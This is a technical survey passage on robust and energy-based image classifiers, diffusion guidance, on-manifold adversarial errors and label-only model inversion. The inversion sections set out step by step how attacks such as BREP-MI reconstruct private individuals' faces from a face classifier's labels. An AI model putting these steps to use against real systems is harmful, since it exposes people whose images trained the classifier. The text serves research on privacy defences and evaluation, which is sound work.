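L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, K is the number of classes, and each maximum covers all images x′ within a fixed distance of the starting image. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second term, the attack changes an unrelated image to make the classifier as confident as possible, and training then pushes the class probabilities back towards 1/K. With ten classes, this loss is 2.3 if the probabilities are equal and 6.1 if one class has 99% and the others share the rest. Hein and colleagues' penalty on confidence near noise images worked similarly.

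RATIO makes it harder for a search to find confident predictions far from the data, at least near the kinds of unrelated image used in training. But RATIO doesn't determine the energy, because the same class probabilities can come with different energies. For example, if ten class scores are all 0 or all 100, each class has a probability of 10%, but the energy is about −2.3 in the first case and −102.3 in the second.

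Yin and colleagues constrain the energy itself. They keep the first term of RATIO and replace the second with a loss that treats s(x) = −E(x) as a score for being real:

L_BCE = −E_data[log S(s(x))] − E_contrast[log(1 − S(s(x′)))]

S is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns the score into a probability. The contrast images x′ come from this search:

1. Take an image from outside the training data. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues use 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures.
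2. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to the pixels and take a step of fixed length towards lower energy, without adding noise.
3. Repeat for a set number of steps.
4. Update the network so that s rises at real images and falls at the images the search produced.

Each time training removes one way of reaching low energy, the next search has to find another. If the process works, the searches end at images that are hard to distinguish from the training data. After training, the same kind of search generates new images.

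The logistic function makes training more stable than in JEM. If a real image already has s = 5, the pressure to raise s further is only 0.7% of its full strength, whereas in JEM it never weakens. Adversarial training of the classifier also helps. Yin and colleagues found that the gradients of the energy exploded without it but stayed bounded with it. Batch normalisation still made the joint training unstable, so they first trained a robust classifier in the usual way, then froze the normalisation statistics before adding the energy loss. Anyone who already has a robust classifier can skip the first stage.

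Training this way is stable, but the model no longer learns a density. Yin and colleagues show that at the optimum, the class scores for any possible real image x are zₖ(x) = log p(k | x). The exponentials of these scores sum to one, so the energy is zero for every such image, common or rare. The energy can be used to separate images that could occur in the data from images that could not, but not to identify the more typical ones.

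The starting images again contribute to the result. They are photographs from outside the training set, so they already have the smoothness and structure of natural images. Yin and colleagues can also train the model with searches that start from pure noise, but starting from photographs gave the best images. Knopov reports that their method reaches an FID of about 9 on CIFAR-10, much better than JEM's 38.4.

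### Accuracy, robustness and image quality together

Jiang and colleagues, in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, try to obtain accuracy, robustness and good images from one network. They observe that adversarial training brings the energies of real and attacked images together, while JEM does the same for real and generated images. Their method, EB-JDAT, adds two terms to JEM's training. One teaches the network to classify attacked images correctly. For the other, an attack first looks for a nearby image x̃ with much higher energy than the real image x, and training then reduces the difference:

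min_θ E[max (E(x̃ | x) − E(x))]

They applied EB-JDAT to two later versions of JEM, called JEM++ and SADAJEM. They also compared it with WEAT, which reinterprets a form of adversarial training as an energy-based model. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255 per colour value:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
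| JEM | 92.9% | 4.3% | 8.76 | 38.4 |
| SADAJEM | 96.0% | 29.6% | 8.07 | 17.4 |
| WEAT | 83.4% | 49.0% | 8.97 | 30.7 |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | 90.4% | 64.6% | 7.66 | 39.7 |
| EB-JDAT with SADAJEM | 90.4% | 66.3% | 8.05 | 27.4 |

The most robust network didn't make the best images. Adding EB-JDAT to SADAJEM more than doubled accuracy under attack but worsened the FID from 17.4 to 27.4. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which can shift probability away from the real images. They tested robustness only with standard attacks, not ones adapted to the method. The multi-resolution classifier of Fort and Lakshminarayanan lost most of its apparent robustness under adapted attacks, so Jiang and colleagues' robustness figures may also be too high.

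WEAT's results depend heavily on the starting images. Its FID was 30.7 when the search started from images built with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a dataset. The same network's FID was 177.9 with the starting procedure that Jiang and colleagues used for their comparison.

Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of EB-JDAT without some of its terms. With robust classification alone, accuracy was 89.0% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.0%, but the FID was 173.5. Adding the term for the energies of attacked images reduced the FID to 42.6, and adding JEM's sampling term reduced it only slightly more, to 39.7. The network trained with robust classification alone collapsed during training, which may partly explain its high FID. Even so, the comparison shows that a classifier can be very robust and still give poor images when a search follows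 its energy. Directly constraining the energy near the data improved the images much more than the accompanying gain of 1.7 percentage points in robustness did.

On images from 100 ImageNet classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, EB-JDAT's accuracy was 63.0% without an attack and 32.4% under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues show generated images for this dataset but give no FID.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

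A diffusion model can supply the realism that a classifier's gradients lack. During training, it sees images mixed with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε

Here x₀ is a clean training image and α_t sets how much of it remains at noise level t. The network learns to estimate ε. To generate an image, the model uses this estimate at each step to compute the mean μ_t of the next, slightly cleaner image, then adds fresh noise with variance σ_t².

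Dhariwal and Nichol proposed classifier guidance in *Diffusion models beat GANs on image synthesis* (2021). It follows from Bayes' rule:

∇log p(x_t | y) = ∇log p(x_t) + ∇log p(y | x_t)

The diffusion model estimates the first term on the right, and a classifier trained on noisy images supplies the second. Over one short step, log p(y | x_t) is nearly linear in the image. Multiplying the normal distribution for the next image by p(y | x_t)^s therefore just moves its mean:

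μ_t + s σ_t² ∇log p(y | x_t)

The scale s controls the strength of the guidance. A larger s gives images that the classifier recognises more easily, but it reduces their variety.

The diffusion model provides the image prior that is missing when searching with a classifier alone. It makes the image more like its training data at every step, so the classifier only has to guide the image towards the right class. But this requires a generative model trained on similar images.

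Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the ordinary classifier with a robust one. A standard robust classifier would not work, because it has only seen clean images with small perturbations. Their classifier receives the noise level as an extra input, and they train it as follows:

1. Take a training image, choose a noise level at random and add that much noise.
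2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven gradient steps, keeping the total change within a length of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.
4. Train the classifier to give the correct label for the attacked image.

Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack can make an already very noisy image impossible to classify. At the start of training, most images need no attack because the classifier already makes many mistakes.

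Part of their theoretical case for robustness is mistaken. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves log p(y | x) unchanged, so it affects neither the guidance nor an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. Adversarial training therefore doesn't remove the freedom to add g, as they argue it does. A better reason to use it is that it also controls how the class probabilities change around the noisy training images.

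### How much the robust classifier helped

Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 128 × 128 pixel ImageNet images with each method. The diffusion model already took the class as an input, so even the unguided images belonged to a chosen class. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region generated images occupy.

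| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier, s = 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier, s = 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Nearly all the improvement in FID came from guidance itself. Making the classifier robust reduced FID by only another 0.12. The lower recall in the last row is partly due to the stronger guidance. With s = 1 for both classifiers, the robust one had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53).

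On CIFAR-10, the difference was even smaller. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance. When the strength and type of attack used in training varied, the FID ranged only from 7.60 to 7.67.

FID may be an unfair measure here, because guidance by an ordinary classifier resembles an adversarial attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID. Kawar and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images. The two images in each pair were generated from the same random numbers and for the same class, one with each classifier. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. By majority vote, people preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. In a few cases, the ordinary classifier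 gave better lighting, colour or focus. Robustness gave a modest benefit, much smaller than the one it gives when classifiers generate images without a diffusion model.

### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed in 2021, makes the separate classifier unnecessary. One diffusion network learns to estimate the noise both with and without the class label. At each step, the method combines the two estimates:

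ε̂ = ε(x_t) + w(ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t))

A weight w of 1 gives the ordinary estimate for the class, and larger weights exaggerate the effect of the label. The difference in brackets equals ∇log p(y | x_t) times a known negative factor, so the diffusion model provides the same gradient that classifier guidance takes from a separate network. Ganz and colleagues used this difference as a target when training classifiers to have perceptually aligned gradients.

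Kawar and colleagues point out that a separate classifier still has some uses. It can add new classes without retraining the diffusion model, and it can combine the gradients of several classes in one image. But recent large generators usually rely on classifier-free guidance, as a comparison on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels shows. Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, collected these FID values, apart from the one for the robust classifier, which is for 224 × 224 pixels:

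| Generator | Type | FID without guidance | FID with classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Robust classifier | 36.0 | – |
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 6.95 | – |
| LDM-4 | Diffusion | 10.56 | 3.60 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | Diffusion-like | 5.9 | 1.42 |
| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive | – | 1.92 |
| TEM-XL | Energy-based | 3.82 | – |

An autoregressive model such as VAR-d30 builds an image in a fixed sequence of parts, each predicted from the earlier ones.

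Yin and colleagues report that their robust classifier matches VAR-d16, a smaller relative of VAR-d30, and beats the guided version of LDM-4. If they measured FID in the same way, theirs is below 3.60, a very large improvement on the 36.0 of 2019. The best guided model in the table is still well ahead, at 1.42. But their network also classifies images robustly.

Lee and colleagues' TEM-XL shows that an energy-based model doesn't need a robust classifier to make good images. It works on a compressed version of the image and, like JEM, trains on samples from its own search. It also learns to match the internal activations of a pretrained vision model. In a smaller version of TEM, this matching reduced the FID from 42.8 to 19.9, so the pretrained model adds information that the energy loss alone did not provide.

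Lee and colleagues also varied how long the search ran after training. Extending it from 40 to 60 steps improved both the FID and the Inception Score. Beyond 60 steps, the Inception Score kept rising but the FID got worse, because the samples became sharper and more typical of their class but less varied. Generating plausible new images therefore requires stopping the search before it reaches the lowest energy it can find.

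## Searching a generator's outputs for typical class members and for realistic errors

A search can also stay among plausible images by considering only the outputs of a fixed generator and using the classifier to pick out those that belong to a class. Boundary-repelling model inversion does this with labels alone, by looking for the output whose label stays the same under the largest changes. On face classifiers, it often produced images that a second classifier assigned to the right person, although this measure probably overstates how many look like that person. Similar searches can find realistic images that a classifier gets wrong, but requiring those errors to be robust discards many genuine errors.

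### Latent vectors instead of pixels

A generator G turns a latent vector z, often about 100 random numbers, into an image G(z). A search over pixels can make any change to the image. A search over latent vectors can make only the changes that the generator can draw. For a class score f, the gradient with respect to z is

∇_z f(G(z)) = J_G(z)ᵀ ∇ₓf

where J_G is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latent numbers. Each column of J_G is a change the generator can make to the image, tangent to the surface formed by its outputs. Multiplying by the transpose takes the dot product of the classifier's gradient with each of these changes, so any part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface disappears.

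The generator therefore keeps the images plausible while the classifier's score steers the search toward the target class. But a generator can produce only the kinds of images it has learned to produce, and some may still contain patterns that fool the classifier. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, trained a generator during the search, rewarding it both for realism and for the class score of a CIFAR-10 classifier. With an ordinary classifier, the generator soon learned to add a little noise that raised the score. Its images reflected the public photographs used to teach it realism more than the classifier's training data. A generator fixed before the search can't learn to add such noise, but the search may still find outputs that fool the classifier.

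### How boundary-repelling model inversion works

Model inversion means using access to a trained classifier to reconstruct inputs representative of a class. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who can submit images to a face classifier but sees only the label it returns. The paper's method, BREP-MI, is based on the assumption that the farther a point lies from the decision boundary, the better it represents its class.

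For a target class c, let M(z) be the score of c minus the highest other score for the image G(z). The attacker wants to increase M but can observe only whether it is positive. Let h(z) be 0 if the label is c and −1 otherwise, and let u₁ to u_N be random directions of length 1. The estimated direction of increase is

ĝ(z, R) = (1/N) Σₙ h(z + Ruₙ) uₙ

Like the gradient of a smoothed score, this is an average of random directions weighted by the classifier's answers. Only the points that lose the label count, and each one pushes the search away from itself. The whole procedure is as follows:

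1. Draw random latent vectors until the classifier assigns one of the resulting images to class c.
2. Place 32 random points on a sphere of radius R around this vector, starting with R = 2, and obtain the label of each one's image.
3. If any label differs from c, move the centre a short way along ĝ. Undo the move if the new centre no longer has label c.
4. If all 32 labels are c, record the centre and multiply the radius by 1.3.
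5. Stop after 1,000 iterations without success at the current radius, and return the last recorded centre.

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the class fills a vertical strip between horizontal positions 0 and 10. The current point is at 7.9, the radius is 3, and the four test points lie to the right of it, above it, to the left of it and below it. Only the right-hand point, at 10.9, changes label. The estimate is ¼ × (−1) × (1, 0) = (−0.25, 0), so with a step size of 1, the point moves left to 7.65.

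After three more steps the point is at 6.9, and all four labels match. The radius grows to 3.9, and three slightly longer steps bring the point to about 5.9. The next radius is 5.07, which doesn't fit in a strip 10 wide, so the search returns 5.9. The result is closer to the middle than the starting point was, but not exactly at it.

### The theorem and its limits

If M is linear in z, Kahla and colleagues prove that the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

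1 − C · M(z)²(d − 1)² / (R²‖∇M‖²)

where d is the number of latent dimensions and C is a constant. The bound approaches 1 as the radius grows.

The result is stronger with two classes and a flat boundary, where the expected estimate points exactly away from the boundary as soon as the sphere crosses it. The part of the sphere beyond the boundary is a cap centred on the direction straight towards the boundary, so by symmetry the sideways parts of its points cancel on average. A larger sphere helps because more of the sampled points land in the cap.

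A single gradient estimate is still rough. In 100 dimensions, an estimate from 32 points typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the true gradient, so it is more than 70 degrees off. The search makes progress because the errors partly cancel over many steps.

For a curved boundary, the numerator of the bound gains a term proportional to L²R⁴, where L limits how quickly the gradient of M can change. After division by R², the original term shrinks as the radius grows, but the new term grows, so the guarantee is strongest at a radius proportional to √(M/L).

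The theorem concerns only the direction of each step, and a linear M has no maximum, so the idea that the search ends at a typical member of the class needs separate evidence.

### Results on face classifiers

Kahla and colleagues tested the method on three collections of celebrity photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They trained the generator on some of the people in each collection and the target classifier on others. They then tried to reconstruct the faces of 300 people in CelebA, 50 in Pubfig83 and 200 in FaceScrub. A reconstruction counted as successful if a separate classifier, trained on the same people as the target classifier, identified the right person.

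They compared BREP-MI with GMI and KED-MI, two attacks that use the target classifier's gradients. They also repeated the experiment with a generator trained on FFHQ, a large and varied collection of faces:

| Private faces | Faces used to train the generator | GMI | KED-MI | BREP-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Other people in CelebA | 32.0% | 82.0% | 75.7% |
| Pubfig83 | Other people in Pubfig83 | 24.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
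| FaceScrub | Other people in FaceScrub | 19.0% | 48.0% | 35.7% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 9.0% | 48.3% | 46.0% |
| Pubfig83 | FFHQ | 28.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 12.0% | 60.0% | 39.2% |

An attack that used confidence scores but no generative adversarial network never exceeded 4%.

The comparison with GMI is the best evidence that robustness helps. Both attacks used the same generator, and GMI had the advantage of exact gradients, but it maximised the class probability at a single point. Kahla and colleagues think it got stuck at sharp peaks that don't represent the class. KED-MI, which did much better than GMI, also looks for a neighbourhood with high probability. But its generator was trained with help from the target classifier, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from searching for a neighbourhood.

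Training the generator on FFHQ instead of on faces from the same collection lowered BREP-MI's success on CelebA by about 30 percentage points but raised it on Pubfig83 and FaceScrub. The same-collection generators were trained on images of only 33 people for Pubfig83 and 330 for FaceScrub, compared with 9,177 for CelebA. A varied set of faces from elsewhere can evidently be more useful than a small set from the same collection.

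The results depended less on the classifier's architecture and the random starting point. Against two other architectures on CelebA, BREP-MI succeeded for 72.0% and 63.3% of people. Three runs from different random starting points had success rates of 75.7%, 76.3% and 75.7%. Reconstructing one person took roughly 10,000 to 16,000 queries, so limiting queries is a possible defence.

Kahla and colleagues also attacked a classifier of the digits 0 to 4 with a generator trained only on the digits 5 to 9. The search for a 0 began at an image resembling a 6 and ended at one that looked more like a 0. The searches for 2 and 3 started from meaningless images. The attack succeeded for every digit except 2. A generator can therefore produce images of classes absent from its training data, but not reliably.

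### Whether the farthest point is typical

The same experiments provide a partial test of the central assumption. For the CelebA attack, Kahla and colleagues recorded how many of the 300 searches reached each radius and how often the evaluation classifier recognised the person at that stage. These are some of the results:

| Radius | Searches that reached it | Person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 300 | 23.0% |
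| 4.39 | 300 | 56.0% |
| 7.43 | 300 | 71.7% |
| 12.55 | 213 | 80.3% |
| 16.31 | 61 | 70.5% |
| 21.21 | 5 | 60.0% |
| 35.84 | 1 | 0% |

All 300 searches reached a radius of 7.43, so the rise from 23.0% to 71.7% is measured on the same people throughout. Moving away from the boundary therefore clearly helps at first. The later fall is less certain because the group of people changes at the largest radii and soon becomes very small.

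Kahla and colleagues attribute the fall to curved boundaries, which make the estimate worse at large radii. The generator may be another cause. If its latent vectors consist of 100 independent standard normal numbers, a common choice, nearly all the vectors have lengths close to 10. Points on a sphere of radius 12.55 around such a vector have lengths of about 16, which the generator would almost never receive in normal use. On a large sphere, the classifier may therefore be labelling some images that don't look like faces, in which case passing a test based on those labels is weak evidence that the centre is typical.

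The attacker can't tell from labels alone where to stop. In this experiment, stopping everyone at the best radius would have gained little.

Another difficulty is that a point far from the boundary may not be typical of its class. In the strip from the two-dimensional example, the upper and lower test points always keep their label, so the search never moves up or down, and the result could lie at any height. If nearly all the class's real members are near the bottom, a point far up the strip is atypical even though it is just as far from the boundary. Distance from the boundary depends on where the other classes are, so in a face classifier, the search may favour features that distinguish a person from the others in the training set over features the person usually shows.

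Scores far above those of real members are also a warning sign. When Mejia and colleagues adjusted pixels to maximise the score for "bird", the result scored 150 on an ordinary network, compared with an average of 11 for training images. Even on an adversarially trained network, the result scored 44, compared with an average of 7.

### Successes that people may not recognise

The success rates depend on how another classifier labels the reconstructions. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, checked this kind of evaluation with Gemini 2.0, a model that takes images and text. They showed it a reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the images showed the same person. In a test on real photographs, Gemini answered "yes" for 93.8% of matching sets and 4.4% of mismatched ones.

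They did not include BREP-MI, but they did test KED-MI and two newer attacks that use gradients, PPA and IF-GMI. The last column gives the share of the reconstructions rejected by Gemini that the evaluation classifier nevertheless accepted:

| Attack and private faces | Generator's training faces | Accepted by classifier | Accepted by Gemini | Rejected by Gemini but accepted by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
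| KED-MI, CelebA | CelebA | 80.5% | 65.7% | 78.4% |
| KED-MI, CelebA | FFHQ | 54.6% | 36.1% | 52.2% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |

MetFaces consists of faces from works of art. With a generator trained on it, Gemini accepted reconstructions as matches at a lower rate than it wrongly accepted mismatched photographs, so its answers are not evidence that the attack reproduced anyone.

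In the first row, the evaluation classifier accepted 81.6% of the images that Gemini accepted and 78.4% of those that Gemini rejected. The classifier's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, so it is almost useless for predicting whether Gemini would recognize the image as the right person.

Ho and colleagues argue that many of the rejected images contain adversarial features that transfer from the target classifier to the evaluation classifier. One evaluation classifier assigned 89.0% of the rejected PPA images to the target person, but only 0.9% of unrelated photographs to names chosen at random. The agreement is therefore not due to chance, but it could come from partial resemblance. The evaluation classifier picks from a fixed list of people, so it may pick the target because of a few shared features, while Gemini accepts an image only if the match is convincing.

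BREP-MI's 75.7% is therefore best read as a measure of how often classifiers agree. People may recognise a considerably smaller share of its images, and it is unclear whether requiring a large sphere reduces the gap.

### Later attacks that need only labels

Label-only attacks have since moved away from searching for the farthest point. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) still uses robustness, but only to estimate the hidden confidence score. The attacker adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to public images of the target class and measures the error rate μ. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance to it is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A linear classifier that the attacker trains then converts this distance into a confidence score. For example, if σ is 1, an error rate of 16% gives a distance of about 1, and a weight vector of length 1.5 then gives a confidence of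 82%. With ten classes, each of the other nine gets 2%.

A second network learns to turn these confidence lists into images by minimising its squared error on the attacker's own images. Because the lists contain little beyond the class and one estimated number, the network's best output is close to an average of those images. Much of what it reconstructs may therefore not come from the target classifier.

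*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) replaces the search with substitute classifiers. The attacker uses the target's labels to train a generator and classifiers that imitate the target, then runs a gradient-based attack on those classifiers. The reported success was more than 15% better than the previous best label-only attack on every benchmark. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) trains a diffusion model on public images labelled by the target classifier. The model can then generate an image for any class without a separate search. Both attacks learn from labels across many images, so the advantage of BREP-MI is its simplicity more than its results.

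General-purpose image generators may remove the need to collect public images. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a commercial generator to produce pictures of each class and discard those that the target classifier labels differently. They then add increasing noise to the remaining pictures until labels start to change, and keep the noisy copies as extra examples. They want to map the area up to the boundary, whereas BREP-MI tries to move away from it. For a class such as "dog", the pictures reflect mainly what the generator learned about dogs in its own training. A private individual is a harder target because there is no name to use in the prompt.

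### Whether robust classifiers reveal more

Adversarial training makes a classifier's gradients look more like its training data, so it may also make that data easier to reconstruct. Mejia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two ordinary networks and one adversarially trained network. Starting from a uniform grey image, they followed the gradient of each class score. The ordinary networks produced sharp lines and repeated patterns, while the robust one produced clearer pictures of single objects. An ordinary network labelled its image a bird within 3 steps, while the robust network took 1,136, because after adversarial training many fewer small changes to the grey image could produce that label.

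The reconstructions kept backgrounds that most images of a class share, such as water behind ships, but lost details such as the lettering on trucks. One would expect this of typical class members rather than copies of training images. For the robust network, the average distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training image was 82.4, compared with 97.1 for an ordinary network of the same design. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because each network's own features determined which training image counted as nearest. Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish recovering particular images from recovering general trends.

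Evidence is mixed on whether robust training increases the risk of membership inference. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that all six robust training methods it tested increased the risk. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves that the risk can rise or fall, depending on the size of the perturbations and of the training set. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) found that greater robustness did not necessarily increase leakage.

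The newest evidence on model inversion supports a link between a classifier's robustness and how much it leaks about its training data. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) examined defences designed to make a face classifier retain less information about its inputs, and found that these defences worked when they made the classifier less adversarially robust. Across 18 classifiers, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attacks of three sizes together accounted for about 93% of the variation in leakage. With four measurements and only 18 classifiers, such a close fit could be due to chance, although the result held up under many variations of the analysis. It didn't hold for defences that obstruct the attacker's gradients.

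None of the classifiers in that comparison was robust in the usual sense. Under changes of 8/255 per colour value, two had less than 1% accuracy and the rest had 0%. Their robustness differed only under much smaller changes, the middle size of which was about an eighth of one grey level. Smith and colleagues had earlier found that more robust face classifiers revealed more to adaptive attackers, which is better evidence about substantially robust classifiers.

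Torp and colleagues then tested the link directly by reversing adversarial training. At each step, they slightly perturb an image of one person until the network classifies it as another, then train the network to give that second answer. They also train it on clean images as usual. The network learns to rely more on faint patterns that help it classify images but mean nothing to people. In an experiment with ten networks, half of them trained this way, the success rate of inversion fell from 84% to 6.5%. However, this training also makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

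Two of their other experiments help show what inversion recovers. In one, they trained a network on faces with randomly assigned names. The network memorised the names almost perfectly, but the attack failed because each name covered a random mixture of people, so there was no typical face to recover. In the other, they deleted more than 97% of the pixels in each training image. The attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images. The reduced images lacked most of the detail in the resulting faces, so the generator must have supplied it.

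These success rates again come from an evaluation classifier of the kind Ho and colleagues criticise. Reversed adversarial training could lower them partly by making adversarial features transfer less well. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Torp and colleagues also report better protection when they measure distances in the embedding of a separate face-recognition network. They tested only attackers with full access to the classifier, so the effect on label-only attacks is unknown.

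### Errors on the data manifold

A generator can also help find images that a classifier gets wrong. An ordinary adversarial example usually contains faint noise that no camera or pen would produce. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, look for errors among plausible images instead. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image that the classifier mislabels even though its original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution.

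They worked with handwritten letters and digits, pictures of clothing, faces, and a synthetic dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts. For the synthetic letters they knew exactly how each image arose, so they knew the true manifold. For the others, they trained a separate generator on each class and searched as follows:

1. Convert a test image into a latent vector of ten numbers.
2. Change the vector to increase the classifier's loss, with no number changing by more than 0.3.
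3. Generate the image for the new vector.
4. Stop when the classifier's label changes.

Training the generator only on 5s is meant to ensure that the altered image is still a 5. The results included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. Such errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The generator's quality also limits the approach. Some altered letters were misshapen, and most altered faces were not very realistic.

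By contrast, when Stutz and colleagues searched for the synthetic letter closest to each ordinary adversarial example, they almost always got back the original test image. The perturbation had therefore moved the image almost perpendicularly off the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on training sets of 250 to 40,000 images. With more data, the classifiers made fewer errors on new images and became harder to fool on the manifold, but their resistance to ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold errors are test errors found by deliberate search. Training on these errors improved accuracy considerably on the synthetic letters, where the manifold was known. The benefit shrank as the manifold became harder to approximate, and it disappeared for images of clothing.

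Casper and colleagues searched for larger and more persistent errors in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022). They altered an image generator's latent representations to create recognisable features that make ImageNet classifiers choose a particular wrong class when the feature appears in a photograph. They optimized the features over many photographs and varied conditions, as in expectation over transformation, and some still worked when printed and photographed.

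Casper and colleagues also used the features to guess which mistaken associations a classifier had learned. They tested each guess by pasting one natural image into another and checking whether the predicted error occurred. A feature made by an optimizer could owe its effect to a faint pattern within it, but if an ordinary photograph of the same object has the same effect, the association is probably real.

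### What a robustness requirement discards

Requiring an error to survive noise excludes mistakes that depend on an exact arrangement of pixels or latent values. It also excludes genuine mistakes close to the decision boundary, which may be most of the mistakes a good classifier makes. The search by Stutz and colleagues stops as soon as the label changes, so its errors lie just beyond the boundary, where a little noise could restore the right answer.

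Suppose moving along one latent direction gradually turns a 5 into a 6. The classifier's label changes from 5 to 6 at position 0, but people still see a 5 until position 0.5. The realistic errors are the images between these two positions. If we add Gaussian latent noise with standard deviation σ, an image at position t keeps the label 6 with probability Φ(t/σ). With σ = 1, even the most stable error, near position 0.5, keeps its wrong label only 69% of the time.

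A search that requires 95% survival has to go past position 1.64. The images there really are 6s, so the search would report correct classifications as robust errors. With σ = 0.1, errors beyond position 0.16 pass the test, about two thirds of the range. A better classifier has a narrower gap between the two positions, so the same amount of noise discards a larger share of its errors.

The type of noise matters as much as its strength. Random latent noise can change the features that make a digit a 5, whereas changes in position, lighting or background usually don't. An ambiguous 5 may therefore stay misclassified under all of those changes. Errors that persist in this way are especially relevant to a camera system that sees an object from many angles. For a system that reads each handwritten form once, an error still matters even if a slightly different pen stroke would have prevented it.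 Recording how often each error persists, instead of discarding those below a threshold, keeps both kinds available for inspection.
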